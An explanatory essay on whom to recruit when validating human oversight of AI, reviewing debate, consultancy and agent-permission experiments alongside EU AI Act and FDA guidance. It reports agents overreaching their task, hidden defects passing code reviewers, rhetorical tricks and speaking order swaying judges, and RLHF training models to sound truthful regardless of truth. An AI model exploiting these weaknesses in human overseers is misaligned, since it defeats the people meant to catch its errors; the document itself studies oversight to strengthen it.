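# Choosing which human overseers to test when validating AI oversight protocols

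## What does a test on human overseers show, and which overseers is it about?

Human oversight of AI means people checking what an AI system produces or does and stepping in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. An oversight protocol is a set procedure for this, often with AI help. It specifies who looks at what, with which tools, and what follows from their decision. The overseer, called a judge, rater or reviewer in some studies, is the person whose judgement the protocol relies on.

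A protocol has an error rate only when particular people carry it out, so anyone who wants to know how well it works has to recruit people and watch them use it. The intended overseers are everyone who would be allowed to do the job once the protocol is in use. A study could recruit from the bottom of that group's range of ability (least-capable overseers) or from near the middle (typical overseers). It could also recruit people with recognised skill in the subject of the AI's work (expert overseers), who may or may not belong to the group. For a hospital's diagnostic AI, the least-capable overseer would be a weak radiologist, not a random member of the public.

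### Misses and false alarms

Suppose an AI system writes changes to a company's software. A second AI model writes a critique of each change, listing possible faults. A human reviewer reads both, then accepts or rejects the change. Suppose also that the system submits 1,000 changes in one month, of which 50 contain a serious fault. The reviewer accepts 10 of the 50 faulty changes and rejects 95 of the 950 sound ones.

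The miss rate is the share of bad outputs or actions that the overseer accepts, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of good ones that the overseer rejects, here 95 out of 950, or 10%.

Accuracy alone reveals little about these two error rates. The reviewer made 89.5% of the decisions correctly, but someone who accepted every change without reading it would score 95%, with a miss rate of 100%. Many oversight experiments prevent this by making half of the items wrong. Accuracy then equals one minus the average of the two error rates, but it still doesn't show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports 78% accuracy for people who questioned a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time. That could mean a miss rate and a false alarm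 rate of 22% each, or a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 4%.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. This is a model from the psychology of perception in which a person accumulates cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. The model separates ability from caution. In its simplest form, ability is

d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 2.1. A colleague with exactly the same ability but stricter habits could bring the miss rate down to 5%, at the price of rejecting about 32% of the sound changes, or some 300 a month. With only one of the two rates in hand, nobody can tell a skilled overseer from a strict one.

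Misses also have more than one cause. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a formal analysis of people who question a language model before accepting its answer, puts separate bounds on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. In the software example, the critic model might overlook the fault in 5 of the 50 faulty changes, and the reviewer, who relies on it, accepts all 5. The critic identifies the fault in the other 45, but the reviewer still accepts 5 of them. A more careless reviewer might accept 15, which would double the miss rate from 20% to 40%. A perfectly careful reviewer would still miss 10%, unless they could find faults that the critic had overlooked. The choice of participants therefore matters more for protocols that leave more of the work to the person.

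### What the test is for

Developers run exploratory tests to improve a protocol. They can use whoever is available, stop halfway and rewrite the instructions. A validation test comes at the end, to show that the finished protocol works for its intended users. Makers of medical devices already run validation tests of this kind. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) presents its experiment, which had ten participants, as a proof of concept. That sample is reasonable for an exploratory test but much too small for validation.

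It also matters whether a test compares two protocols or estimates how often one of them fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers better training labels after a debate than after hearing one side or seeing the answer alone. In a comparison like this, the participants' general ability partly cancels out. If they do ten points worse than the eventual overseers would under both protocols, the better protocol still comes out ahead. This fails if one protocol suits skilled people and the other suits novices, which is a real possibility. Ability doesn't cancel out when a test estimates one protocol's failure rate, so a sample more capable than the eventual overseers will make the protocol look safer than it is, and a less capable sample will make it look worse.

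### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

Much of the relevant research is on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. Three of its designs come up often.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that judges pick the true answer more often than not.

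In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate and a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that would score well. If the people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

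Consultancy also resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person often just decides whether to accept one model's answer. The resemblance is loose, because nobody instructs a commercial model to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a variant called open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. This seems closer to how people use AI systems in practice.

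Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into a research programme. It tests a model whose ability falls between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who lack some of the model's knowledge, try to get reliable work out of it. They may use any technique except consulting experts or anything experts have written. When they are satisfied, experts grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

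The test is a rehearsal for a time when AI systems may exceed the best human experts, which would put everyone in the position of the non-experts. In the rehearsal, real experts can still catch the mistakes. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without experts correcting them. Their programme ends by judging whether any strategy of the type under study is good enough and, if none is, how often the strategies fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. They ran a simpler experiment, in which participants could only chat with the model and answer keys replaced the experts.

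### Two reasons for recruiting non-experts

There are two quite different reasons to put non-experts in the overseer's seat, and they are easy to confuse.

One reason to recruit non-experts is to create a capability gap, a difference in skill at the task between the AI and the person checking it. Khan and colleagues expect human evaluation to turn into "non-experts overseeing experts" as models improve, and they designed their experiment to match. A novice recruited for this reason stands in for a future expert who will oversee a much stronger model.

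The other reason to test non-experts is that they may be the people who will do the job. If so, a study of how well the job gets done should recruit people like them. Its participants are then not proxies for a different kind of overseer.

The two reasons lead to different decisions about whom to leave out. Bowman and colleagues assigned five people to each of two question-answering tasks, then dropped one person from each. Working without the model, the person dropped from one task had scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The person dropped from the other task had scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. Both had beaten the model's best result. Dropping them was correct for a study of the capability gap, since there was no gap for these two, but it would have been a mistake for estimating how a workforce of hired raters would perform, because a real workforce includes such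 people. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, chosen by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. This selection doesn't undermine the capability gap, which came from another part of the design, but the judges represent a future workforce only if the employer screens equally hard.

A researcher can create the gap without recruiting less able people. Khan et al. and Michael et al. both asked judges questions about short stories that only the AI or human experts could read. Most of the 19 participants in the study by Michael et al. were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, who are not weak judges of arguments. In one of their two tasks, Bowman et al. limited participants' time instead, giving them five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A study could therefore serve both purposes by recruiting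 the engineers who will review an AI's code and hiding part of the code base from them.

It is uncertain how closely such artificial gaps resemble real ones. Khan and colleagues concede that future models may surpass their human supervisors in ways other than having read more. A judge who reasons well but has not read the text is in a different position from one who has read it but cannot follow the argument.

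Overseers can also be chosen to represent a range of beliefs rather than a level of ability. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on factual claims about COVID-19. It selected 34 judges with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, to cover the range of opinion among the people a debate would have to work on.

### Who the intended overseers are

Paid raters supply the scores and comparisons used in training. An AI company or its contractor hires them, trains them and can stop using those who do badly, so the employer largely decides how weak the weakest raters are. Paid raters are also the easiest overseers for researchers to recruit. Bowman and colleagues hired their participants through the data-labelling company Surge AI, which handled qualification and training, and Khan and colleagues used a similar platform, Pareto. The participants in an experiment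 on training feedback may therefore be nearly the same people who give that feedback in practice.

Ordinary users are a much wider group of overseers. Many AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running commands on a computer or sending messages, pause for the user's permission before a risky step. Nobody selects or trains these users, and they usually want the task finished. The least capable of them can just manage to install the product.

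Professionals check AI decisions as part of their work. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiology department in which an AI tool flags possible bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist who uses the tool corrects individual errors, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for gradual decline in the tool's performance. All three are overseers, but their tasks and skills differ, and one person can both use the system and oversee it. Medical licensing sets a minimum level of ability, but there may be no such minimum in hiring or credit scoring.

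Specialists inside AI companies review the behaviour of their companies' models, sometimes before anyone outside has access. They include developers who study a system's behaviour in aggregate and staff who examine single suspicious actions. These specialists are few and highly skilled, and they see the strongest models first, so the capability gap between overseer and model may be widest for the most able overseers. Novices in a study of this group are only stand-ins for the specialists.

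A claim about "the weakest overseers" means little until it is clear which of these populations it refers to.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will set legal conditions for many of the professionals through its duties on high-risk systems. Some of these systems are products, or safety components of products, already covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. The others fall into the eight areas of Annex III, which the law firm Cuatrecasas lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A high-risk system is still classed as high-risk when a human is in the loop.

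In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. This double check is not required in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under the law.

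Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Under these conditions, a validation study of a high-risk system that recruited untrained members of the public would test people who could not lawfully oversee the system. The law requires every overseer to have some minimum level of competence, but neither article specifies what that level is.

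None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. Under the new timetable, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The wording of the two articles did not change. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also softened a more general duty in Article 4, so providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

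*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of ways to check that oversight under Article 14 is effective, from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for example, that the overseer has received training and been told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but it can certify oversight that does not work. In practice, firms tend to point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned competent people, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

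In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while testers recorded whether they noticed its errors and overrode the decisions they should have, to estimate how often oversight fails. Langer and colleagues also consider experiments that compare oversight designs, such as different ways of explaining the AI's output. Both kinds of experiment need money and people trained in empirical methods, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using experiments where the checklist leaves doubt. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, went further and called for mandatory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval of high-risk systems.

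The final Act contains no such mandate, and some of its requirements would be hard to test in any form. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier discuss how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias, and argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of that bias. Standards may fill part of the gap. The German standards body DIN published the draft European standard on human oversight for comment in August 2026, as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias and another on the competency of people who review biometric matches.

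Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat an experiment, but mention changes of personnel as one possible trigger. An experiment that certifies only the people who took part would need repeating for every new hire. A test could stay valid much longer if it certified the protocol for anyone the deployer might lawfully assign, but its participants would have to cover the range of people who might get the job.

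## Whom do oversight experiments recruit now?

Most experiments on oversight protocols recruit online workers who know little about the subject but have a good record of following instructions. Some experimenters then keep only the workers who did well in a trial. The resulting samples contain few experts and leave out many of the people who would do the job badly.

### The first debate experiments

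Screening goes back to the first human experiments on debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) recruited 194 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker had 90 seconds to answer a two-option question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some saw an argument for each answer with supporting quotations, some saw only the quotations, and some saw only the story. Fourteen experienced writers supplied the arguments, and no AI took part. Workers earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, to discourage guessing, and the experimenters included catch trials to identify anyone who wasn't paying attention. Workers were more accurate when they saw the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further.

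A follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and used stronger judges. Parrish and colleagues hired 32 freelancers through Upwork, gave them a pilot task and kept the 16 who did best. They based the time limit of five minutes per judgment on the pace of those 16. The arguments still didn't help. Under the milder of two incentive schemes, judges picked the wrong answer 17% of the time without arguments and 20% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. It is hard to guess how the arguments would have affected the other 16, because weaker judges have more to gain from a good argument but may also be easier to mislead.

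Michael and colleagues' judges, who were mostly student debaters, were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When skilled humans replaced the AI as debaters and consultants, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Khan and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy with AI consultants. According to *Confirmation bias*, their judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. A judge's error rate therefore depends on both the judge and the AI, and a study that holds either one fixed provides little evidence about other pairings.

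Research on AI-written critiques began in the same period. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but they are also better critics.

### Did the participants check the AI or defer to it?

Bowman and colleagues got a much more encouraging result in 2022. Surge AI paid their participants at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Excluding the best unaided performer on each task, the remaining eight people averaged 75% on exam questions and 77% on story questions when they could chat with the model. The model alone scored at most 66% and 67%. All eight scored above 71% with the model's help.

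The participants said they asked the model for separate facts before asking for an answer, or put each option to it as a true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between. They also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers usually don't.

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that conversations about the exam questions were shorter when they ended in a correct answer. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in those conversations, compared with 5.6 in conversations that ended in a wrong answer. They did best when they sent the model no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on the story questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

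The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a hard question tends to produce both a long conversation and a wrong answer. Some rough arithmetic makes the suggestion more plausible, though. Unaided participants scored 57% on these four-option questions. If they knew some answers and guessed the others at random, they knew about 43% of them. The model also scored 57% when asked directly. Someone who answered the 43% they knew and copied the model on the rest would score

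0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is what the assisted participants scored. This assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, about five points below the observed score, so participants there probably did get something more out of the conversation.

If this explanation is right, the exam result depended mostly on what the participants happened to know. A person who knew only 20% of the answers would reach about 66% by the same strategy, which is no better than the model's best score. As models improve, there will be fewer questions that a participant can answer and the model can't.

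### Careful workers who still deferred

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. For the first, they recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and required that researchers had accepted at least 97% of each person's past submissions. Participants received £18.16 each and spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial before answering four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They could chat with GPT-3.5, which they knew to be right most of the time. The experimenters replaced anyone who averaged under two minutes per question or failed too many comprehension questions.

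Recchia and colleagues found that participants scored 55% before the chat and 71% after it, while the model alone scored 75%. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no measurable difference.

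These participants could have scored higher by copying the model, but they showed some ability to detect its errors. Each faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. That is a miss rate of about 62%, compared with 100% for copying the model. Their overall accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 18%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 in the signal detection model, poor but above zero. Even this may overstate their ability. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer during the chat, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40 others, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the correct answer from its replies, or did both.

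Recchia and colleagues suspected that some Prolific workers had not been committed enough, so they screened harder for the second experiment. They chose 106 British freelancers from Upwork who had completed a miniature version of the task and whom a project manager or the lead researcher judged timely, committed and co-operative. These participants answered 48 questions over several weeks, and most earned at least $840. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, did about 20 minutes of online research and recorded their screens. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

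The extra commitment didn't produce much oversight. Participants averaged 74% without the list and 73% with it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many had looked for something that contradicted the answer and, finding nothing, took that as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple protocols and that expert judges might be less prone to this bias. But they knew of no published test in which people using an oversight protocol did better than people who had only seen a frontier model's answer.

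Scores in the second experiment varied very little between people, with a standard deviation of four points in one group and six in the other. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six points over 48 questions if everyone had been equally able and every question equally hard. Screening may have left only people of similar ability. It is also possible that people who mostly defer to the same model score about the same as the model, whatever their own ability. An experiment that gave every participant the same fallible adviser could therefore hide large differences in how well they would catch errors alone.

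### Choosing judges by how well they reason

Salman Rahman and colleagues screened participants more heavily for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They paid 650 English-speaking US residents on Prolific about $16 an hour to complete a survey of their beliefs about COVID-19. They shortlisted 158 who gave clear and consistent answers, while keeping a demographic balance, and cut these to 68 by checking whether people had taken enough time and answered thoroughly. The 68 judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of one AI consultant. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring "thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning". They also discarded sessions that were incomplete or suspiciously short.

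Fewer than one in twelve of the original 650 judged a debate. They were selected only partly for skill, because the design also needed equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views.

Judges were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after a consultancy, with GPT-4o arguing in both. The last round of selection makes this ten-point difference hard to interpret. Before hearing any argument, judges were right 63% of the time in the debates and 61% in the consultancies, so the debate judges were not noticeably better informed. But Rahman and colleagues had picked them for reasoning well about an AI's arguments, the skill that debate requires, and all of them had practised during the consultancies. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the judges rather than from debate. Testing the same 51 people under both protocols, in random order, would separate the two effects.

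### Large samples with one judgment each

Two experiments from October 2026 recruited many more people and asked much less of each. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 Prolific users with English as their first language and a 95% approval rate. The questions were about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy barely changed with consultancy, going from 51% to 49%.

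In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) recruited only people with a 100% approval rate. Participants took a comprehension check and a practice round, then read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. They earned $4.50, plus $0.50 for naming the culprit. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute.

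In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side. Speaking order mattered more. Participants found the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41% when the accuser spoke second. The participants had spotless records on Prolific, which evidently didn't protect them against either influence.

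Both research groups gave each participant a single debate, which Carro and colleagues did to stop one debate from affecting judgments of the next. But an individual's error rate can't be calculated from one answer. An average error rate of 42% could mean that each judge is wrong 42% of the time, or that 42% of the judges are always wrong and the others never are. These two possibilities would call for very different choices of overseer.

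### People who review an AI agent's actions

Experiments with AI agents are closer to the work that many users now do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided whether an agent could carry out actions, some of which overstepped its task. The 34 people who used ordinary permission prompts each saw seven overreaching actions and together approved 96 of the 238, a miss rate of 40% in an exploratory analysis. When people wrote their own permission rules in advance, their rules and later decisions together blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the ordinary prompts did, though only 16 people in this first sample wrote rules.

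Overseers who actively check an agent's work can still miss its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw coding agents. They tested the code and looked over the results, but none of their checks could have revealed the hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a great deal. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants overseeing an agent that operates a computer also overlooked small but consequential errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change accuracy.

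If active, confident people miss errors in this way, then screening for diligence will not identify good overseers. Researchers could also study people who already oversee AI systems in their work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studies developers who use software agents, but it is exploratory and qualitative and does not measure error rates. It criticises most other research on oversight for being conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

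### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Overseers | Screening, training and pay | What they judged | Main result | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | Catch trials; feedback after each question; $0.15 a question, plus $0.40 if correct | Human-written arguments about a story | Arguments did not help | Comparison of each worker's speed and accuracy |
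| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16 Upwork freelancers | Best half of 32 in a pilot; incentives to abstain when unsure | Human-written arguments and counter-arguments | Arguments did not help | Main results pooled |
| Bowman and colleagues | 8 Surge AI workers | Best unaided performer on each task removed; at least $20 an hour | Answers from a chat assistant | 75% and 77% with the model; 66% and 67% for the model alone | Everyone above 71% |
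| Michael and colleagues | 19 participants, mostly student debaters | Recruitment from a debate team | Human and AI debates about a story | Debate beat consultancy | Main results pooled |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 judges hired through Pareto | Chosen from 30 trained judges for agreement and clear explanations | AI debates about a story | Judges did better with debate than with consultancy | Main results pooled |
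| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | 192 Prolific workers | 97% approval; tutorial; time and comprehension checks; £18.16 | Answers from GPT-3.5 in a chat | 71%; model alone 75% | Main results pooled |
| *Confirmation bias*, second experiment | 106 Upwork freelancers | Trial task; judged on commitment; $17.50 a question | Answers from GPT-4, with online research | 74% without AI-written research questions, 73% with them | Standard deviation of 4 to 6 points |
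| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 Prolific workers for consultancy, 51 of them for debate | Three rounds of selection from 650; about $16 an hour for the survey | GPT-4o's arguments about COVID-19 | 70% with debate, 60% with consultancy | Main results pooled by belief |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 Prolific workers | 95% approval; English as first language | Claude Opus 4.5's arguments about technology | 41% before debate, 58% after | One debate per person |
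| Liu and colleagues | 369 Prolific workers | 100% approval; practice round; 31 exclusions; $4.50, plus $0.50 if correct | AI debates about detective stories | Rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 points | One debate per person |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 people with ordinary permission prompts | Preregistered exclusions, which left 94 of 100 people across three groups | Actions proposed by an AI agent | They approved 40% of overreaching actions | Main results pooled; seven overreaching actions per person |

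Nearly everyone in the debate, consultancy and chat experiments was a novice in the subject or had no access to the text being discussed. Yet most had passed some test of diligence, language or reasoning. Unlike the others, Bowman and colleagues removed the strongest people rather than the weakest.

### Why researchers filter

Careless participants make it harder to tell two protocols apart. If a fraction g of participants answer at random under either protocol, a true difference of D between the protocols shrinks to (1 − g)D, and the number of participants needed to detect it grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − g)². If 30% of participants are guessing, a ten-point difference shrinks to seven, and the experiment needs about twice as many people.

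Cheating is also a concern, because online participants can look up answers or ask a chatbot. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, at least one participant broke the rules by consulting an outside source. In their second, they banned generative AI and had participants record their screens. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating by the two people they removed, but thought it more likely that one was very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

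Rahman and colleagues spent about $1,970 to survey 650 people, or roughly $3 each. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues used 106 freelancers at $840 or more each, for a total of at least $89,000. When participants cost that much, it makes sense to spend a little on finding out who will take the task seriously.

These reasons are good when an experiment compares protocols, but much weaker when it estimates how often a protocol will fail in use.

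### What the filter hides

An approval rate measures how often people complete online tasks to the satisfaction of those who set them. It is a weak indicator of whether they can spot a bad argument, as the results of Liu and colleagues illustrate. Screening by approval rate may therefore exclude the laziest participants but keep many diligent people with poor judgment.

Excluding participants after the fact can hide more, because it removes the behaviour that makes oversight fail. Researchers drop participants who skim an AI's argument, even though an overseer who skims a permission prompt in deployment still approves the action. The effect on an average can be fairly small. Suppose the 369 people whom Liu and colleagues kept had been checking an AI's work with a miss rate of 40%, and the 31 they excluded would have accepted everything. The miss rate for all 400 would be about 45%. But a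 deployer who assigned one of those 31 people to a critical task would get no protection.

Selecting people by performance can distort the average much more. If half of the applicants miss 20% of errors and the other half miss 40%, the whole group misses 30%, while a sample drawn from the better half misses 20%. A short pilot sorts people imperfectly, so the real distortion would be smaller. Even so, guidance on testing nuclear control rooms warns against picking good performers.

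Filtering also makes it harder to learn which abilities matter. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy correlated only weakly with scores on tests of numeracy (0.25) and logical reasoning (0.15). In the second, legal or medical experience had no significant effect. These abilities may not matter much for such tasks, but correlations also shrink when everyone in the sample is similar, so the results can't show how a much less able person would do.

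The freelancers Recchia and colleagues chose may represent the workforce of a data-labelling company that screens applicants the same way. But they would poorly represent ordinary users of AI agents, who don't have to pass a trial before approving an agent's actions.

### Language models in place of human judges

Many researchers now avoid recruitment by using a weaker language model as the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues did this to compare debate, consultancy and direct answers across many tasks. Decisions are easier to collect from models than from people. Carro and colleagues collected 507 from people and more than 75,000 from models.

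Experiments with model judges can sometimes predict whether a protocol will help or hinder human judges. *Confirmation bias* points out one such case. When the overseen model was wrong, Kenton and colleagues' model judges did better if they saw a debate than if they saw only the model's argument for its preferred answer. Recchia and colleagues found a similar benefit among people who read arguments for both sides.

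The experiments by Carro and colleagues, which used the same questions for people and models, are less reassuring. Debate helped people, but among five commercial models given no instructions about what to believe, it significantly improved the accuracy of only GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. It reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. One reason may be that the models knew more than the people to begin with. Before reading any debate, the five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for the people in the debate condition. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold false beliefs. Under those instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, so it may have been following its instructions more than weighing the arguments.

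Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o judge more like their human participants by giving it personas based on the participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. With these personas, GPT-4o was right up to 79% of the time after a debate, compared with 70% for the participants. Without a persona, it was also right 70% of the time, but it agreed with the human judge on only 68% of the debates. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently would agree on 58%. So a model can match people's average accuracy while making many of its mistakes on different questions.

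Using model judges in place of people is a serious limitation if the aim is to find out what an AI could get past a human overseer. A protocol that prevents models' errors may not prevent the errors people make. Tests with model judges also don't show how much ability varies among the people an employer might hire, and they don't reproduce the other ways people depart from a protocol. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for instance, at least one freelancer handed the work to someone else.

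## Whom must medical-device makers test?

Medical devices pose much the same recruitment problem as oversight protocols, because the safety of a device such as an infusion pump depends on who operates it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, gives its main advice on testing them with people in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Human factors engineering means designing a product around what its users can and can't do.

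The advice is not binding, so manufacturers may use another method if it satisfies the law. The FDA's August 2026 edition of the same guidance seems to have changed little about whom they should test. According to Research Collective, a medical-device human factors firm, the agency updated its definitions, shortened the section on documentation and deleted an outline for reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the revision as a clarification. The agency still expects manufacturers to run validation tests with representative users from each distinct population.

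### From describing users to tracing errors

A manufacturer first describes everyone who will handle the device. This group can include installers and cleaners as well as clinicians and patients. The 2016 text lists traits that affect how well someone can use the device, such as strength, eyesight, memory, literacy, emotional state, experience with similar devices and motivation to learn a new one. For people who review AI-written code, a similar list might include programming experience, knowledge of the code base and willingness to look for faults.

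The manufacturer then divides the users into groups. Two groups count as distinct populations if they perform different tasks with the device or if their traits would probably lead them to interact with it differently. The FDA treats children and adults as distinct, as it does health professionals and lay users. It tells manufacturers to concentrate on differences that could affect use of the device.

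Device makers next identify the critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if someone does them wrongly or not at all. Analysts break the use of the device into steps and ask what could go wrong at each. Using a blood glucose meter involves seven steps, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the reading. The FDA ranks tasks by the severity of the harm because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and many errors surprise testers when they first watch people use the device. A rare task can therefore still be critical. For someone overseeing an AI agent that asks permission before acting, refusing a request to delete a company's customer database would be a critical task, but approving a harmless request to read a file would not.

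Before the final test, the manufacturer tries to remove the hazards it has found. The best remedy is a design that makes the error impossible, such as a connector that fits only the correct port. Guards and alerts come second. Warnings and training come last, partly because people forget them. Earlier exploratory tests can use the company's own staff, but the FDA cautions that these participants may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful", which makes problems look rarer or less important than they are.

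The validation test uses the final design under realistic conditions and covers every critical task. At least 15 people from each distinct population take part. The testers don't help participants or ask them to think aloud. Participants can consult the instructions if real users would have them, but the testers don't tell them to.

Afterwards, the testers interview participants about every error and near miss to find its cause. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants begin flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, as do two others who avoided the error. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake. In another hypothetical example, a user ignores a real overheating warning because the device has given so many false alarms. A manufacturer can't deal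 with errors on critical tasks by promising extra training unless it has data showing that the training works.

### The rule on participants

The FDA considers it most important that test participants "represent the population of intended users". Within each user group, they should reflect the range of relevant characteristics. The sample should therefore include the least capable users, but the agency does not tell manufacturers to test only them or to recruit more of them than their share of the population.

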